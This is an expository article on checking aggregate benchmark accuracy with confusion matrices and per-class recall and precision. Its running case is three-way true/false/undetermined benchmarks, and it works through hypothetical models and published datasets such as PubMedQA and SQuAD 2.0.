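# Per-class accuracy and confusion matrices as a check on aggregate benchmark scores

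## What accuracy counts and what a confusion matrix shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with predetermined correct answers. A common summary of a model's performance is accuracy, the fraction of items it answers correctly. Accuracy doesn't show which kinds of item the model got wrong or what it answered instead. A confusion matrix shows both. It is a table that counts, for each correct answer, how often the model gave each possible answer. This information matters a good deal on benchmarks that offer an answer such as "undetermined" alongside "true" and "false", because a model may score well on them while hardly ever giving that third answer.

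### What the premises leave out

*ClosureBench* (2026), by Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, tests how language models treat missing information. In one case, a software service may go into production if it has passed its unit tests, which are automatic checks on its code, and has deployment approval. Service F has passed its unit tests. The model must decide whether the statement "Service F may go into production" is true, false or undetermined.

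The premises contain nothing about Service F's approval. A reader who treats them as a partial record answers "undetermined", because the approval may exist without being listed. A reader who treats them as complete answers "false", because any approval would be stated in the premises or derivable from them. Both answers are logically sound, because the readers make different assumptions about what missing information means.

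The reader who answers "undetermined" follows the open-world reading, in which anything the premises neither state nor imply is unknown, while the reader who answers "false" follows the closed-world reading, in which it is false. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) described the two as rival assumptions behind systems that answer questions from databases. An airline's database lists every flight, so someone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse may conclude that it does not connect the two cities.

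Reiter's other example is a table of four teachers, a to d, and three students. Two of its four entries show that teachers a and b teach student B. If asked who does not teach B, a system using the closed-world reading answers c and d. On the open-world reading, the system cannot name anyone, because the table contains only positive facts. To cover all twelve pairs of teacher and student, an open-world table would also need eight negative entries, and Reiter notes that negative facts generally far outnumber positive ones. The closed-world reading allows these entries to be left out, but only if whoever keeps the table knows everything about who teaches whom. If they were unsure whether a teaches the third student, a missing entry would misleadingly imply that a does not.

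IELTS, an English-language test, uses the open-world reading. Candidates mark statements about a text as true, false or not given. "False" is correct only if the statement contradicts the text, and "not given" covers statements the text neither supports nor rules out.

Under Reiter's definition of the closed-world reading, if a positive statement can't be proved, its negation counts as true. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents closed-world and open-world datasets built from short sets of facts and if-then rules in English. If neither "Charlie is quiet" nor its negation follows from the facts and rules, a closed-world reader answers "false" to "Charlie is quiet" and "true" to "Charlie is not quiet", while an open-world reader answers "unknown" to both. A closed-world reader therefore divides the undetermined items between "true" and "false", in proportions that depend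 on how many of the statements contain a negation.

Premises containing "or" cause more trouble. "Ann or Ben has the key" implies neither that Ann has it nor that Ben has it, so a closed-world reader rejects both claims and contradicts the premise. Reiter showed that such contradictions cannot arise in a consistent Horn database, which is roughly one without either-or facts or conclusions.

Neither reading is right in every case. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) state in *When Absence Is Evidence* that failure to find something supports a "no" only when the evidence covers the whole scope of the question, and that otherwise the answer should stay unknown. Belardinelli and colleagues accordingly include a mixed rule, the local closed-world assumption. The prompt lists the kinds of fact on which the record is complete, and the reader may treat a missing fact as false only if it is one of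 those kinds.

### Gold labels and the rules behind them

Benchmark designers must choose how to interpret such items before they can mark them. An item's gold label is the answer that counts as correct. The answering rule determines the gold label and includes how to interpret missing information.

Belardinelli and colleagues assign gold labels by a short procedure. A program applies the if-then rules to the stated facts until nothing new follows. If the statement is among the results, its gold label is true. If it is not, and the listed facts explicitly deny it, the label is false. Only when both checks fail does the reading of missing information come into play:

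- on the open-world reading the label is unknown;
- on the closed-world reading it is false;
- under the local rule it is false if the prompt lists that kind of fact as complete, and unknown otherwise.

The program never infers that an if-then rule's conclusion is false because the rule did not apply. Even a proven lack of approval would not show that Service F must stay out of production, since the rule gives one way to get permission and does not exclude others. The label "false" in that case comes only from the closed-world reading.

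A class is one of the possible gold labels, here true, false or undetermined. An item's gold label is undetermined when the given information does not settle the question. Other names for this label in benchmarks are unknown, uncertain, neutral, indeterminate and unanswerable. The class share is the fraction of items whose gold label is that class. In the open-world datasets of Tafjord and colleagues, each class has a share of one third. The predicted share is the fraction of items to which the model gives that label, correctly or not. The two shares can match even when the model makes many mistakes, because wrongly giving the label to some items can offset failing to give it to others that should have it.

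Rule substitution means answering by a rule other than the one the task states. It can still match many of the gold labels, because different rules give the same answer wherever the premises settle the question. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote 320 scenarios and posed each one under the open-world, closed-world and local rules, for a total of 960 items. In 128 scenarios the premises prove or explicitly deny the statement, so the gold label is the same under all three rules. A simple baseline that reads missing information in one fixed way, whatever the prompt states, scores 70.00% on the 960 items. But it never gets all three versions of a scenario right in the other 192, where the gold label depends on the rule.

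### Rows, columns and the diagonal

A confusion matrix has one row and one column for each class. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025) defines the entry in row i and column j as the number of items that belong to class i and that the model assigned to class j. The orientation is a convention that varies between papers. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020) and *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) also put the gold labels in rows and the model's answers in columns, while *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the answers in rows. Anyone who misreads the orientation will confuse recall with precision, the two per-class measures below, so the axis labels are worth checking first. The matrices here have gold labels in rows.

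Each row contains the items of one class, sorted by the model's answer. Dividing the row's sum by the total number of items gives the class share. Each column contains the items that received one answer, sorted by gold label, and dividing its sum by the total number of items gives the predicted share. The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the items whose answer matches the gold label. Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal divided by the total number of items. Each cell off the diagonal counts one kind of error, such as answering "false" when the gold label is "undetermined".

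Two more quantities come from dividing a diagonal cell by a total:

- class recall = diagonal cell ÷ row total, the share of a class's items that the model labels correctly (many papers call it per-class accuracy);
- class precision = diagonal cell ÷ column total, the share of the model's answers of one kind that are correct.

All of this assumes that every output is one of the permitted labels. Language models sometimes produce something else, which requires either an extra column in the table or a rule for scoring it. Belardinelli and colleagues count as wrong any output that their program cannot parse.

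### Two models with the same accuracy

In this hypothetical example, models A and B answer the same 1,000 items, and the task states the open-world reading. The gold label is true for 450 items, false for 450 and undetermined for 100.

Model A:

| Gold label | Answer: true | Answer: false | Answer: undetermined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 423 | 27 | 0 | 450 |
| False | 18 | 432 | 0 | 450 |
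| Undetermined | 18 | 80 | 2 | 100 |
| Total | 459 | 539 | 2 | 1,000 |

Model B:

| Gold label | Answer: true | Answer: false | Answer: undetermined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 386 | 44 | 20 | 450 |
| False | 45 | 385 | 20 | 450 |
| Undetermined | 7 | 7 | 86 | 100 |
| Total | 438 | 436 | 126 | 1,000 |

The diagonal of Model A's matrix adds up to 423 + 432 + 2 = 857, and that of Model B's to 386 + 385 + 86 = 857. Both models therefore score 85.7% and make 143 errors each. Model A makes 98 of its errors on undetermined items, while Model B makes 14.

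The rows of the tables show that the two models have very different class recalls. Model A correctly labels 94.0% of the true items, 96.0% of the false items and 2.0% of the undetermined items. Model B correctly labels 85.8%, 85.6% and 86.0%. Model A is better on the true and false items, which make up nine-tenths of the benchmark, but fails almost completely on the undetermined ones. Accuracy weights every item equally, and Grandini and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot identify the classes on which a model does worst. Opitz makes the more general point that any single number drawn from the matrix loses important information.

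The column totals also show the same failure. Model A answers "undetermined" to 2 items in 1,000, a predicted share of 0.2%, while the class share is 10%. Model B's predicted share is 12.6%, slightly too high. Calculating the predicted share requires only a count of the answers, not gold labels, so it is an easy first check for anyone who knows roughly how many undetermined items a benchmark contains.

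Model A's bottom row also shows that it labeled 80 undetermined items "false" and 18 "true". A model making a closed-world assumption would produce these counts if about four-fifths of the statements were positive and the rest negated. A model that avoids the third option for some unrelated reason might produce them too, so the counts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why recall and precision answer different questions

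Recall estimates the probability that the model gives the right answer to an item of a given class. Precision estimates the probability that an answer is right when the model gives it. Opitz writes both as conditional probabilities, with recall conditioned on the gold label and precision on the model's answer. Someone deciding whether to use a model on questions that may have no settled answer needs the recall of the undetermined class. Someone who already has the model's answer but no gold label needs the precision of that answer.

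| Class | Recall, A | Recall, B | Precision, A | Precision, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 94.0% | 85.8% | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| False | 96.0% | 85.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Undetermined | 2.0% | 86.0% | 100.0% | 68.3% |

Model A has perfect precision on the undetermined class because it gave that answer for two items and was correct both times. A report that quoted this figure alone would make the model's worst class look like its best. The sample is also so small that a third, incorrect "undetermined" answer would have lowered precision to 67%.

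Model A recalls 96.0% of the false items, its highest recall for any class, but 107 of its 539 "false" answers are wrong, so its precision for "false" is about 80%. Of those 107 errors, 80 are on undetermined items, where the premises leave the question open.

Model B instead answers "undetermined" too often. It correctly labels 86 of the 100 undetermined items, but it also gives that answer for 40 items with a definite gold label, 20 true and 20 false, so its precision on the class is 68.3%.

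## How label balance lets one class fail unnoticed

Models A and B tie at 85.7% only because one item in ten is undetermined. If that share changed and the true and false items stayed equal in number, one model would score higher.

### Accuracy as a weighted average of recalls

Each class adds its diagonal cell, divided by the total number of items, to accuracy. That fraction equals the class share times the class recall:

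diagonal cell ÷ total items = (row total ÷ total items) × (diagonal cell ÷ row total)

Adding up the classes gives

accuracy = sum over all classes of (class share × class recall).

Model A's overall accuracy is 0.45 × 94.0% + 0.45 × 96.0% + 0.10 × 2.0%, or 42.3 + 43.2 + 0.2 = 85.7%. The undetermined class adds 0.2 points of a possible 10. In general, a model with zero recall on a class with share p can still reach an accuracy of 1 − p. On these 1,000 items, a closed-world reader who made no mistakes outside the undetermined class would score 90.0%, which is higher than Model B's score, although B gets 86 of the 100 undetermined items right.

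Ties like the one between A and B also occur in practice. In *Findings of the 2016 WMT Shared Task on Cross-lingual Pronoun Prediction*, Guillou, Stymne and colleagues (2016) report on a contest in which systems chose from eight classes to predict the French pronoun that translates an English "it" or "they". Two entries had the same accuracy, 71.31%. One was a neural network that, according to the organizers, completely failed to predict the rare pronouns. The network's recall averaged 50.80% over the eight classes, while the other entry's averaged 61.62%.

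A smaller gap can also matter to whoever depends on the class. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026) had models assign 546 patients' symptom descriptions to one of five medical specialties. Two of the models tied at 78.57% accuracy, but one recalled 75% of the gastroenterology cases and the other 62%. Gastroenterology was the smallest class, with 81 cases, or 14.8% of the test set, so the 13-point difference in recall changed overall accuracy by only 1.9 points. The model with lower recall made up that difference on the other classes.

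### What an accuracy score rules out

Published results often give the accuracy and the label counts but no class recalls. These two figures still put limits on the recall of the undetermined class. Write a for accuracy, p for the share of undetermined items, r for their recall and q for the accuracy on all other items. Then

a = p × r + (1 − p) × q, and so r = (a − (1 − p) × q) ÷ p.

The reader doesn't know q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The hidden recall is lowest if the model got every other item right (q = 1) and highest if it got every other item wrong (q = 0):

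(a − (1 − p)) ÷ p ≤ r ≤ a ÷ p

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. The upper limit is rarely informative because it falls below 1 only when accuracy is lower than the class share. For example, if a model scores 40% on a test where half the items are undetermined, its recall on those items cannot exceed 80%.

The lower limit describes the worst case, in which all of a model's errors fall on the undetermined items. At 85.7% accuracy, errors make up 14.3% of the test, which is enough to cover an undetermined class of 10% completely. The formula gives limits of −43% and 857%, which are cut to 0 and 100%, so any recall is consistent with the score. To guarantee a recall of at least r₀, accuracy must be at least 1 − p × (1 − r₀).

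| Undetermined share | Highest accuracy possible with zero recall | Accuracy that guarantees 50% recall | Accuracy that guarantees 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| One third | 66.7% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

These are limits and not estimates. A model with 85.7% accuracy may well handle undetermined items properly, as Model B does.

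### How the ranking changes with the mix

Suppose the share of undetermined items changes, true and false items split the rest equally, and Models A and B keep the same recall on each class. Each model's new score is then the sum of each class's share multiplied by the model's recall on that class.

| Undetermined share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.1% | 85.7% |
| 10% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
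| One third | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 85.8% |

As p rises from 0 to 1, each model's overall accuracy moves in a straight line from its accuracy on definite items to its recall on undetermined items. Model A's accuracy falls from 95.0% to 2.0%, while Model B's barely changes. A leads by 9.3 points on definite items and B leads by 84 points on undetermined ones, so the models tie when definite items are nine times as common as undetermined ones. The test's designers decide which model scores higher when they set this ratio, perhaps without intending to.

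A class's precision changes with the label mix even when every class's recall stays fixed. When 10% of the items are undetermined, 68.3% of Model B's "undetermined" answers are correct. If only 1% were undetermined, the figure would be 16.3%, because the definite items that B wrongly calls undetermined would far outnumber the undetermined items it labels correctly. If 50% were undetermined, it would be 95.1%.

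Reweighting the classes also changes the ranking of real systems. Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest in which 37 systems labeled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Among the organizers' top eight systems, the one with the highest accuracy, 66.4%, ranks fifth by macro recall, which equals the accuracy a system would have if all classes were equally common. One of the two joint winners had 65.8% accuracy and recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes, while the accuracy leader had recalls of 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. The published figures imply that this winner's weakest class made up nearly half of the tweets, so the weakness lowered its accuracy more than its macro recall.

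A medical screening study found larger swings in accuracy. *Dynamic performance and scenario-based screening strategy of six COPD questionnaires* simulated how accurately six questionnaires detect chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as the share of people who have it rises from 5% to 95%. Accuracy varied by 6 points for the steadiest questionnaire and by 35 for the least steady. Four questionnaires became more accurate as the disease became more common, one became less accurate, and one showed no clear trend.

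### When recalls move with the mix

The calculation for Models A and B assumes that each class's recall stays the same when the class mix changes. Apart from sampling error, this is safe if the model answers each item separately and the new mix is made by reweighting the existing items or dropping some of them at random. It is much less safe if the new mix includes new items.

Medical researchers, who have also studied this problem, call the recall of ill people sensitivity and the recall of healthy people specificity. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, an introductory article, advises readers to treat both as stable for practical purposes. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) disagree in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Most diseases differ from health by degree, and a test errs most often on people close to the dividing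 line, so both measures depend on how many such people the sample contains. In one of their simulations, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when a fifth of the people were ill. In another, with the same share of ill people but fewer borderline cases, the figures were 98% and 99%.

Evidence from actual tests is less uniform. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a statistically significant link between the share of ill people and at least one of the two recalls, sensitivity and specificity, in 8 of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to fall as the disease became more common, but sensitivity showed no systematic trend. In a larger, later sample, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that specificity fell and sensitivity rose as the disease became more common. Leeflang and colleagues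 suspect that a third factor, such as the kind of patient a clinic sees, changes both the share of ill people and the recalls.

Undetermined items vary in difficulty in a similar way. A question is easy to recognize as unanswerable when the text never mentions its subject, and hard when the text almost gives the answer. Adding easy undetermined items to a benchmark will raise recall for the class, even though the model hasn't changed.

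Recall for each class also changes when developers tune a system to a particular mix of classes. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that mixes questions a paragraph answers with questions it does not. Their models estimate the probability that a question is unanswerable and abstain when it exceeds a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the best total score on a development set, a separate batch of items for adjusting models. This worked slightly better than taking the most probable answer, and they suggest this may be because the training and test data have different shares of unanswerable questions. A threshold chosen for a test with few unanswerable questions would generally be higher, which would lower recall on those questions.

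### Baselines and label counts in real datasets

A score means little until one knows what a model could get without reading the items. Guillou and colleagues give the example of an accuracy of 0.7, which may be good or bad depending on the test set. Three simple policies provide points of comparison:

- always giving the most common answer scores the share of the largest class;
- always answering "undetermined" scores p;
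- never answering "undetermined" scores at most 1 − p, which a model reaches only by getting every definite item right.

When the undetermined class is small, failure on it can go unnoticed. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) takes research questions from the titles of biomedical papers and asks for a "yes", "no" or "maybe" based on the abstract without its conclusion. Of the 1,000 questions that experts labeled, 55.2% are "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". Always answering "yes" would score 55.2%, and a model that never answered "maybe" but got everything else right would score 89.0%. On the 500-question test set, a single human annotator working from the same shortened abstracts scored 78.0%, and the best model in the paper scored 68.1%. If "maybe" is about as common in the test set as in the full 1,000, both scores are possible without getting any "maybe" question right.

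The 11.0% share of "maybe" labels depends partly on the labeling rules. Annotators chose "maybe" if a paper found that the answer depended on conditions, or if a question covered several treatments with different results. The label is therefore closer to "it depends" than to "the answer is not in the text". Jin and colleagues concede that "maybe" would strictly fit most research questions, since exceptions nearly always exist, but the task would then be trivial. Annotators instead answered "yes" when the paper's results supported that answer, and "no" when a comparison showed no significant difference. A stricter standard of certainty would have produced a much larger "maybe" class from the same papers.

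For training, the same team also turned 211,300 titles that state a finding into questions. The answer is "yes" for 92.8% of them and "no" for 7.2%. None has the answer "maybe", so a model trained only on this set would have no examples of that class. Always answering "yes" is right on 92.8% of these artificial questions but only 55.2% of the expert-labeled ones.

SQuAD 2.0 has a much larger undetermined class, the unanswerable questions, and its share differs between the parts of the dataset. In the training data, 157 of the 442 articles have no unanswerable questions, and the class makes up about a third of all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues removed such articles from the development and test sets, so the share there is about half.

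In other datasets, the label balance depends on how many suitable questions their makers could find. For SelfAware, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) started with 2,858 seemingly unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora, kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable, and then added 2,337 similar but answerable questions.

| Dataset | Items | Undetermined items | Score if always "undetermined" | Highest score if never "undetermined" |
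|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, expert-labeled | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | 89.0% |
| PubMedQA, artificial | 211,300 | 0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0, training | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33.4% | 66.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0, development | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0, test | 8,862 | 4,332 | 48.9% | 51.1% |
| SelfAware | 3,369 | 1,032 | 30.6% | 69.4% |

The larger share of unanswerable questions makes SQuAD 2.0 scores more informative about abstention. The best of the original models scored 66.3% on the test set, using a measure that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. Even if that model earned full credit on every answerable question, it must have abstained correctly on at least 31% of the unanswerable ones. The human score of 89.5% implies correct abstention on at least 78%.

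"Not enough information" can also be the most common label, as it is in *MedREQAL* (2024), a set of medical questions. Always choosing it is then the majority baseline, and accuracy is more likely to hide a failure on the definite answers. Other datasets drop the class entirely. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that 9.5% of the questions collected for NewsQA, a reading test built on news articles, were unanswerable and that its creators left them out. A score on such a dataset does not measure whether a model can recognize that an answer is missing.

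### What balancing repairs

With three classes of equal size, every constant answer scores 33.3%, and a model that never answers "undetermined" can score at most 66.7%. If the designers balance the test by adding undetermined items, they also measure recall on that class more precisely. The PubMedQA test set should contain about 55 "maybe" questions if its mix matches that of the full 1,000. At a true recall of 50%, the margin of error on 55 items is about 13 points either way. Reweighting the scores so that each class counts equally doesn't reduce this margin, because it gives each of the 55 items more weight without adding any.

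On a test with three equally sized classes, a model that gets one class entirely wrong can score at most 66.7%, but a score below that doesn't show whether a class has failed. Model A scores 64.0% on such a test, and so does a model that gets 64% of every class right, so only the recall for each class distinguishes them.

Balancing doesn't make the undetermined items harder either. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared SQuAD 2.0, whose unanswerable questions people wrote to resemble answerable ones, with two versions in which a program produced the unanswerable questions. All three had roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The best model design, trained separately for each version, scored 67.6% on SQuAD 2.0 but 83.0% and 89.6% on the other two. A developer who adds automatically generated items to a small class may therefore balance the labels but make that class too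 easy.

Wrong gold labels also affect overall accuracy more when their class makes up more of the test set. In a sample of 100 SQuAD 2.0 questions labeled unanswerable, 7 had an answer. If 7% of a class is mislabeled, a model that answers every example in it correctly loses 0.7 points of overall accuracy when the class is 10% of the test set, and 3.5 points when it is 50%.

### Should the test match real use?

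On one view, a test should have the same mix of labels that the model will meet in use. *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing* argues for this in medicine because patients care most about whether their own result is correct. Accuracy weighted by how common the disease is should therefore come first, and sensitivity and specificity matter as means to it. Usher-Smith and colleagues add that a test's recalls are most trustworthy when measured in the population that will use it. By this argument, Model A is better than Model B wherever only 1% of questions are undetermined and all errors matter equally, since A would answer 94.1% of the questions correctly and B 85.7%.

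One argument for weighting classes equally is that a public benchmark has no single use. Even one medical test may be used both to screen the general public and to diagnose individual patients, and *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* (Grunau and Linn, 2018) defines a separate accuracy for each use. The choice of measure also affects what developers build. In the French-to-English part of the pronoun contest, one team submitted two versions of its system. The version trained to maximize average recall over the classes reached 72.03% average recall and 80.79% accuracy, while the version trained without special weight on rare classes reached 66.54% and 85.06%. Ranking by accuracy would have rewarded the team for submitting the second version, which is weaker on rare pronouns.

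However, using equal shares also implies a judgment about how much different errors matter. In the example with Models A and B, equal shares make each undetermined item count 4.5 times as much as a definite one. Opitz recommends comparing the benchmark's class mix with the expected one, giving more weight to class-balanced measures when the expected mix is less certain, and reporting the recall of each class when there are few classes. Reporting the three recalls here would remove much of the dispute, because readers could compute accuracy with either equal shares or the shares from their own work.

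The second reader still has to check that the undetermined items resemble those in real use. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) examined 100 questions labeled unanswerable in a dataset of real search-engine queries and found that 20 were not questions, including a search for a Mariah Carey tour. Recall measured on carefully written near-misses may poorly predict how a model handles queries like that, even if the class share is right.

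## Micro, macro and other averages when a class is never predicted

A reader who knows the recall for each class can average them with any weights. Many results come as a single summary number instead, and a failed class lowers some summaries far more than others. Models A and B, which both have 85.7% accuracy, illustrate this.

### Ten summaries of the same two matrices

For each class i, let sᵢ be its class share, tᵢ its predicted share, Rᵢ its recall and Pᵢ its precision. K is the number of classes and a is accuracy. Several summaries also use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number for each class:

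Fᵢ = 2PᵢRᵢ ÷ (Pᵢ + Rᵢ) = 2 × diagonal cell ÷ (row total + column total)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. On the undetermined class, Model A has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%, which gives an F1 of 3.9%. Model B's F1 is 76.1%.

Two of the summaries subtract the accuracy expected by chance, c = Σ sᵢtᵢ. This is the accuracy a model would have if it gave each answer as often as it does now, but regardless of the item.

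| Summary | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Σ sᵢRᵢ | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Micro precision, recall and F1 | sum of diagonal ÷ all items | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Macro recall | Σ Rᵢ ÷ K | 64.0% | 85.8% |
| Macro precision | Σ Pᵢ ÷ K | 90.8% | 81.6% |
| Mean of class F1 scores | Σ Fᵢ ÷ K | 61.5% | 83.3% |
| F1 of mean precision P̄ and mean recall R̄ | 2P̄R̄ ÷ (P̄ + R̄) | 75.1% | 83.6% |
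| Weighted F1 | Σ sᵢFᵢ | 81.6% | 85.8% |
| Geometric mean of recalls | K-th root of R₁ × … × R_K | 26.2% | 85.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | (a − c) ÷ (1 − c) | 0.740 | 0.759 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | (a − c) ÷ √((1 − Σsᵢ²)(1 − Σtᵢ²)) | 0.755 | 0.760 |

The models differ by almost 60 points in geometric mean and by 0.005 in MCC. Model A even ranks first in macro precision, because both of its "undetermined" answers were correct and that class counts for a third of the average.

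### Why every micro average equals accuracy

A micro average pools the counts of all classes before dividing. Micro precision is the sum of the diagonal divided by the sum of the column totals, and micro recall is the same sum divided by the sum of the row totals. If every item has one gold label and receives one permitted answer, each set of totals adds up to the number of items. Micro precision, micro recall and their harmonic mean, micro F1, then all equal accuracy, so reporting micro F1 alongside accuracy adds no information.

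Micro precision and micro recall are no longer equal if some outputs have no column in the confusion matrix. Suppose a model gives 50 unreadable outputs on 1,000 items and the scorer leaves them out of the column totals. Micro precision then has a denominator of 950 and micro recall one of 1,000, so precision is higher.

### Macro recall and its ceiling

Macro recall estimates the probability of a correct answer when someone picks a class at random and then an item from it. Opitz also describes it as a bet with a one-coin stake on every item. A correct answer pays back 1 ÷ class share, which is 2.22 coins for a true or false item here and 10 coins for an undetermined one. The average profit per coin is K × macro recall − 1, and blind guessing breaks even. The profit per item is 0.92 coins for Model A and 1.57 for Model B. Model A's answers earn only 20 of the 1,000 coins available from undetermined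 items.

A class with zero recall puts a ceiling on this average. The other K − 1 recalls are each at most 1, so the sum of all K is at most K − 1, and

macro recall ≤ (K − 1) ÷ K.

With three classes, macro recall can't exceed two thirds if the model gets every item of one class wrong. So if macro recall is above 66.7%, the model got at least one item of each class right, however the items are divided among the classes. More generally, if macro recall over K classes is M, every class has a recall of at least K × M − (K − 1). For Model B, this lower bound is 57.3%. For Model A, it is negative and so tells us nothing about recall on any single class.

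The guarantee is usually weak. In the 2017 tweet contest that Opitz re-examined, the joint winners had a macro recall of 68.1%, which only implies a recall above about 4% on the worst class, but their actual recall on that class was about 51%. Another of the top eight systems had a macro recall of 64.5%, which is below the ceiling, but its recall on all three classes was between 63.6% and 65.3%. Model A has almost the same macro recall, 64.0%, with a recall of 2% on one class.

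The ceiling also rises with the number of classes. In the pronoun contest described by Guillou and colleagues, the four translation directions had five, eight, eight and nine classes, with ceilings between 80.0% and 88.9%. The best macro recall in any direction was 73.9%, so any of the contest's headline scores could have come from a system that missed every instance of one of the pronouns.

A low macro average also does not identify the weak class. If Model A had recalled 2% of the true items, 94% of the false and 96% of the undetermined, its macro recall would still be 64.0%. Opitz ranked the 37 tweet systems by many summary metrics and by their recall on each class. For the class on which all eight leading systems did worst, the ranking by recall had a correlation of at most 0.14 with any other ranking, so someone who cared about that class could have learned very little from any of the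 averages.

The geometric mean of the recalls is a sharper signal because it is zero exactly when some class has zero recall. With three classes, its cube estimates the chance of getting three items right when one comes from each class, which is 1.8% for Model A and 63.1% for Model B. When a class's recall is near zero, though, the geometric mean depends heavily on a few answers. Model A's is 26.2% with two correct undetermined items, but would be 20.8% with one and 0 with none. The geometric mean also doesn't show which class is failing.

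### Two formulas called macro F1

Two rows of the table are called "macro F1". One is the average of the per-class F1 scores. The other is the F1 of the average precision and average recall across classes, which is how Grandini and colleagues define macro F1. The choice of formula changes Model B's score by 0.3 points and Model A's by 13.6 points, from 61.5% to 75.1%.

The gap comes from the undetermined class, which has perfect precision but only 2% recall. The first formula combines these into a class F1 of 3.9%. The second averages precision and recall separately across classes, so the perfect precision offsets weaker precision on "false" answers, and the low recall is averaged with two high ones.

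Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that the second formula never gives a lower score than the first. The scores are equal only if precision equals recall in every class. Their difference can approach 0.5 when the number of classes, K, is even and 0.5 − 1/(2K²) when K is odd (0.444 for three classes). The difference is largest when some classes have near-perfect precision and almost no recall while others have the reverse. A model that avoids one answer and overuses another moves toward that pattern.

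One of their examples has two classes, 200 correct answers and 10,000 errors, so accuracy is 2%. If the errors split evenly between the two directions, both formulas give 0.02. If all 10,000 go in one direction, the first formula still gives 0.02, but the second gives 0.505.

The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. In another example from Opitz and Burst, shifting a model's answers toward one class raised the F1 of mean precision and mean recall from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowered the mean of class F1 scores from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the mean of class F1 scores for this reason, and ask that authors at least state which formula they used.

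Opitz read the overview papers of 42 classification contests from a recent five-year period and found that macro F1 was the most common measure, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their measure. One team in a 2023 contest reported that it had developed its system with one of the two macro F1 formulas and learned later that the organizers ranked entries by the other.

The two-thirds test also depends on the F1 formula. A class with zero recall has an F1 of zero, so if the mean of three class F1 scores is above 66.7%, no class has zero recall. An F1 calculated from average precision and average recall may not rule this out at the same threshold, depending on how the scoring program handles a class the model never predicts.

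### Division by zero

If Model A had answered "false" on the two undetermined items it got right, its accuracy would be 85.5% instead of 85.7%, and its macro recall would be 63.3% instead of 64.0%. The model would never have answered "undetermined", so precision for that class would be 0 ÷ 0, and a program that averages precision over classes would need a rule for the undefined value.

| Rule for the undefined precision | Macro precision | F1 of mean precision and mean recall |
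|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 57.3% | 60.2% |
| Leave the class out of the precision average | 86.0% | 72.9% |
| Count it as 1 | 90.7% | 74.6% |

The same 1,000 answers can therefore have a macro precision of 57.3% or 90.7%. Under the last two rules, the F1 of the averages is well above two thirds even though the model has zero recall on one class. Counting the undefined precision as 0, as Opitz and Burst do, avoids this misleadingly high score. However, it also makes macro precision very sensitive to small changes, because changing two answers in 1,000 lowers it by 33 points.

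The class's F1 is still defined in its second form, which divides by the row total plus the column total. Here that sum is 100 + 0, so F1 is 0 and the mean over three classes is 60.1%. But a program that drops the class because its precision is undefined would average the other two and report 90.1%. Undetermined items would then affect the score only by lowering the precision of the classes they are wrongly assigned to.

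Leaving out a class makes more sense when its row in the confusion matrix is empty, meaning the test data has no items of that class. Guillou and colleagues excluded such pronoun classes from macro recall. If only the column is empty, the items exist and the model missed all of them. Baygin and colleagues advise authors to report a metric with a zero denominator as undefined unless they fixed a convention for macro averaging in advance.

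### Why kappa and MCC hardly notice the failure

Cohen's kappa and MCC correct for chance, and authors often choose MCC for tests with classes of unequal size. But on Models A and B, both metrics are nearly as uninformative as accuracy.

Kappa and MCC both start with accuracy minus chance agreement. Chance agreement is 0.449 for Model A and 0.406 for Model B, so the numerators are 0.408 and 0.451. Kappa divides the numerator by 1 minus chance agreement, the value the numerator would have if accuracy were perfect. MCC divides it by a quantity based on how evenly the gold labels and the model's answers are spread over the classes. When two models have the same accuracy, any difference in kappa or MCC comes from the row and column totals of the confusion matrix. The undetermined class makes up a tenth of the items, so it contributes little to these totals.

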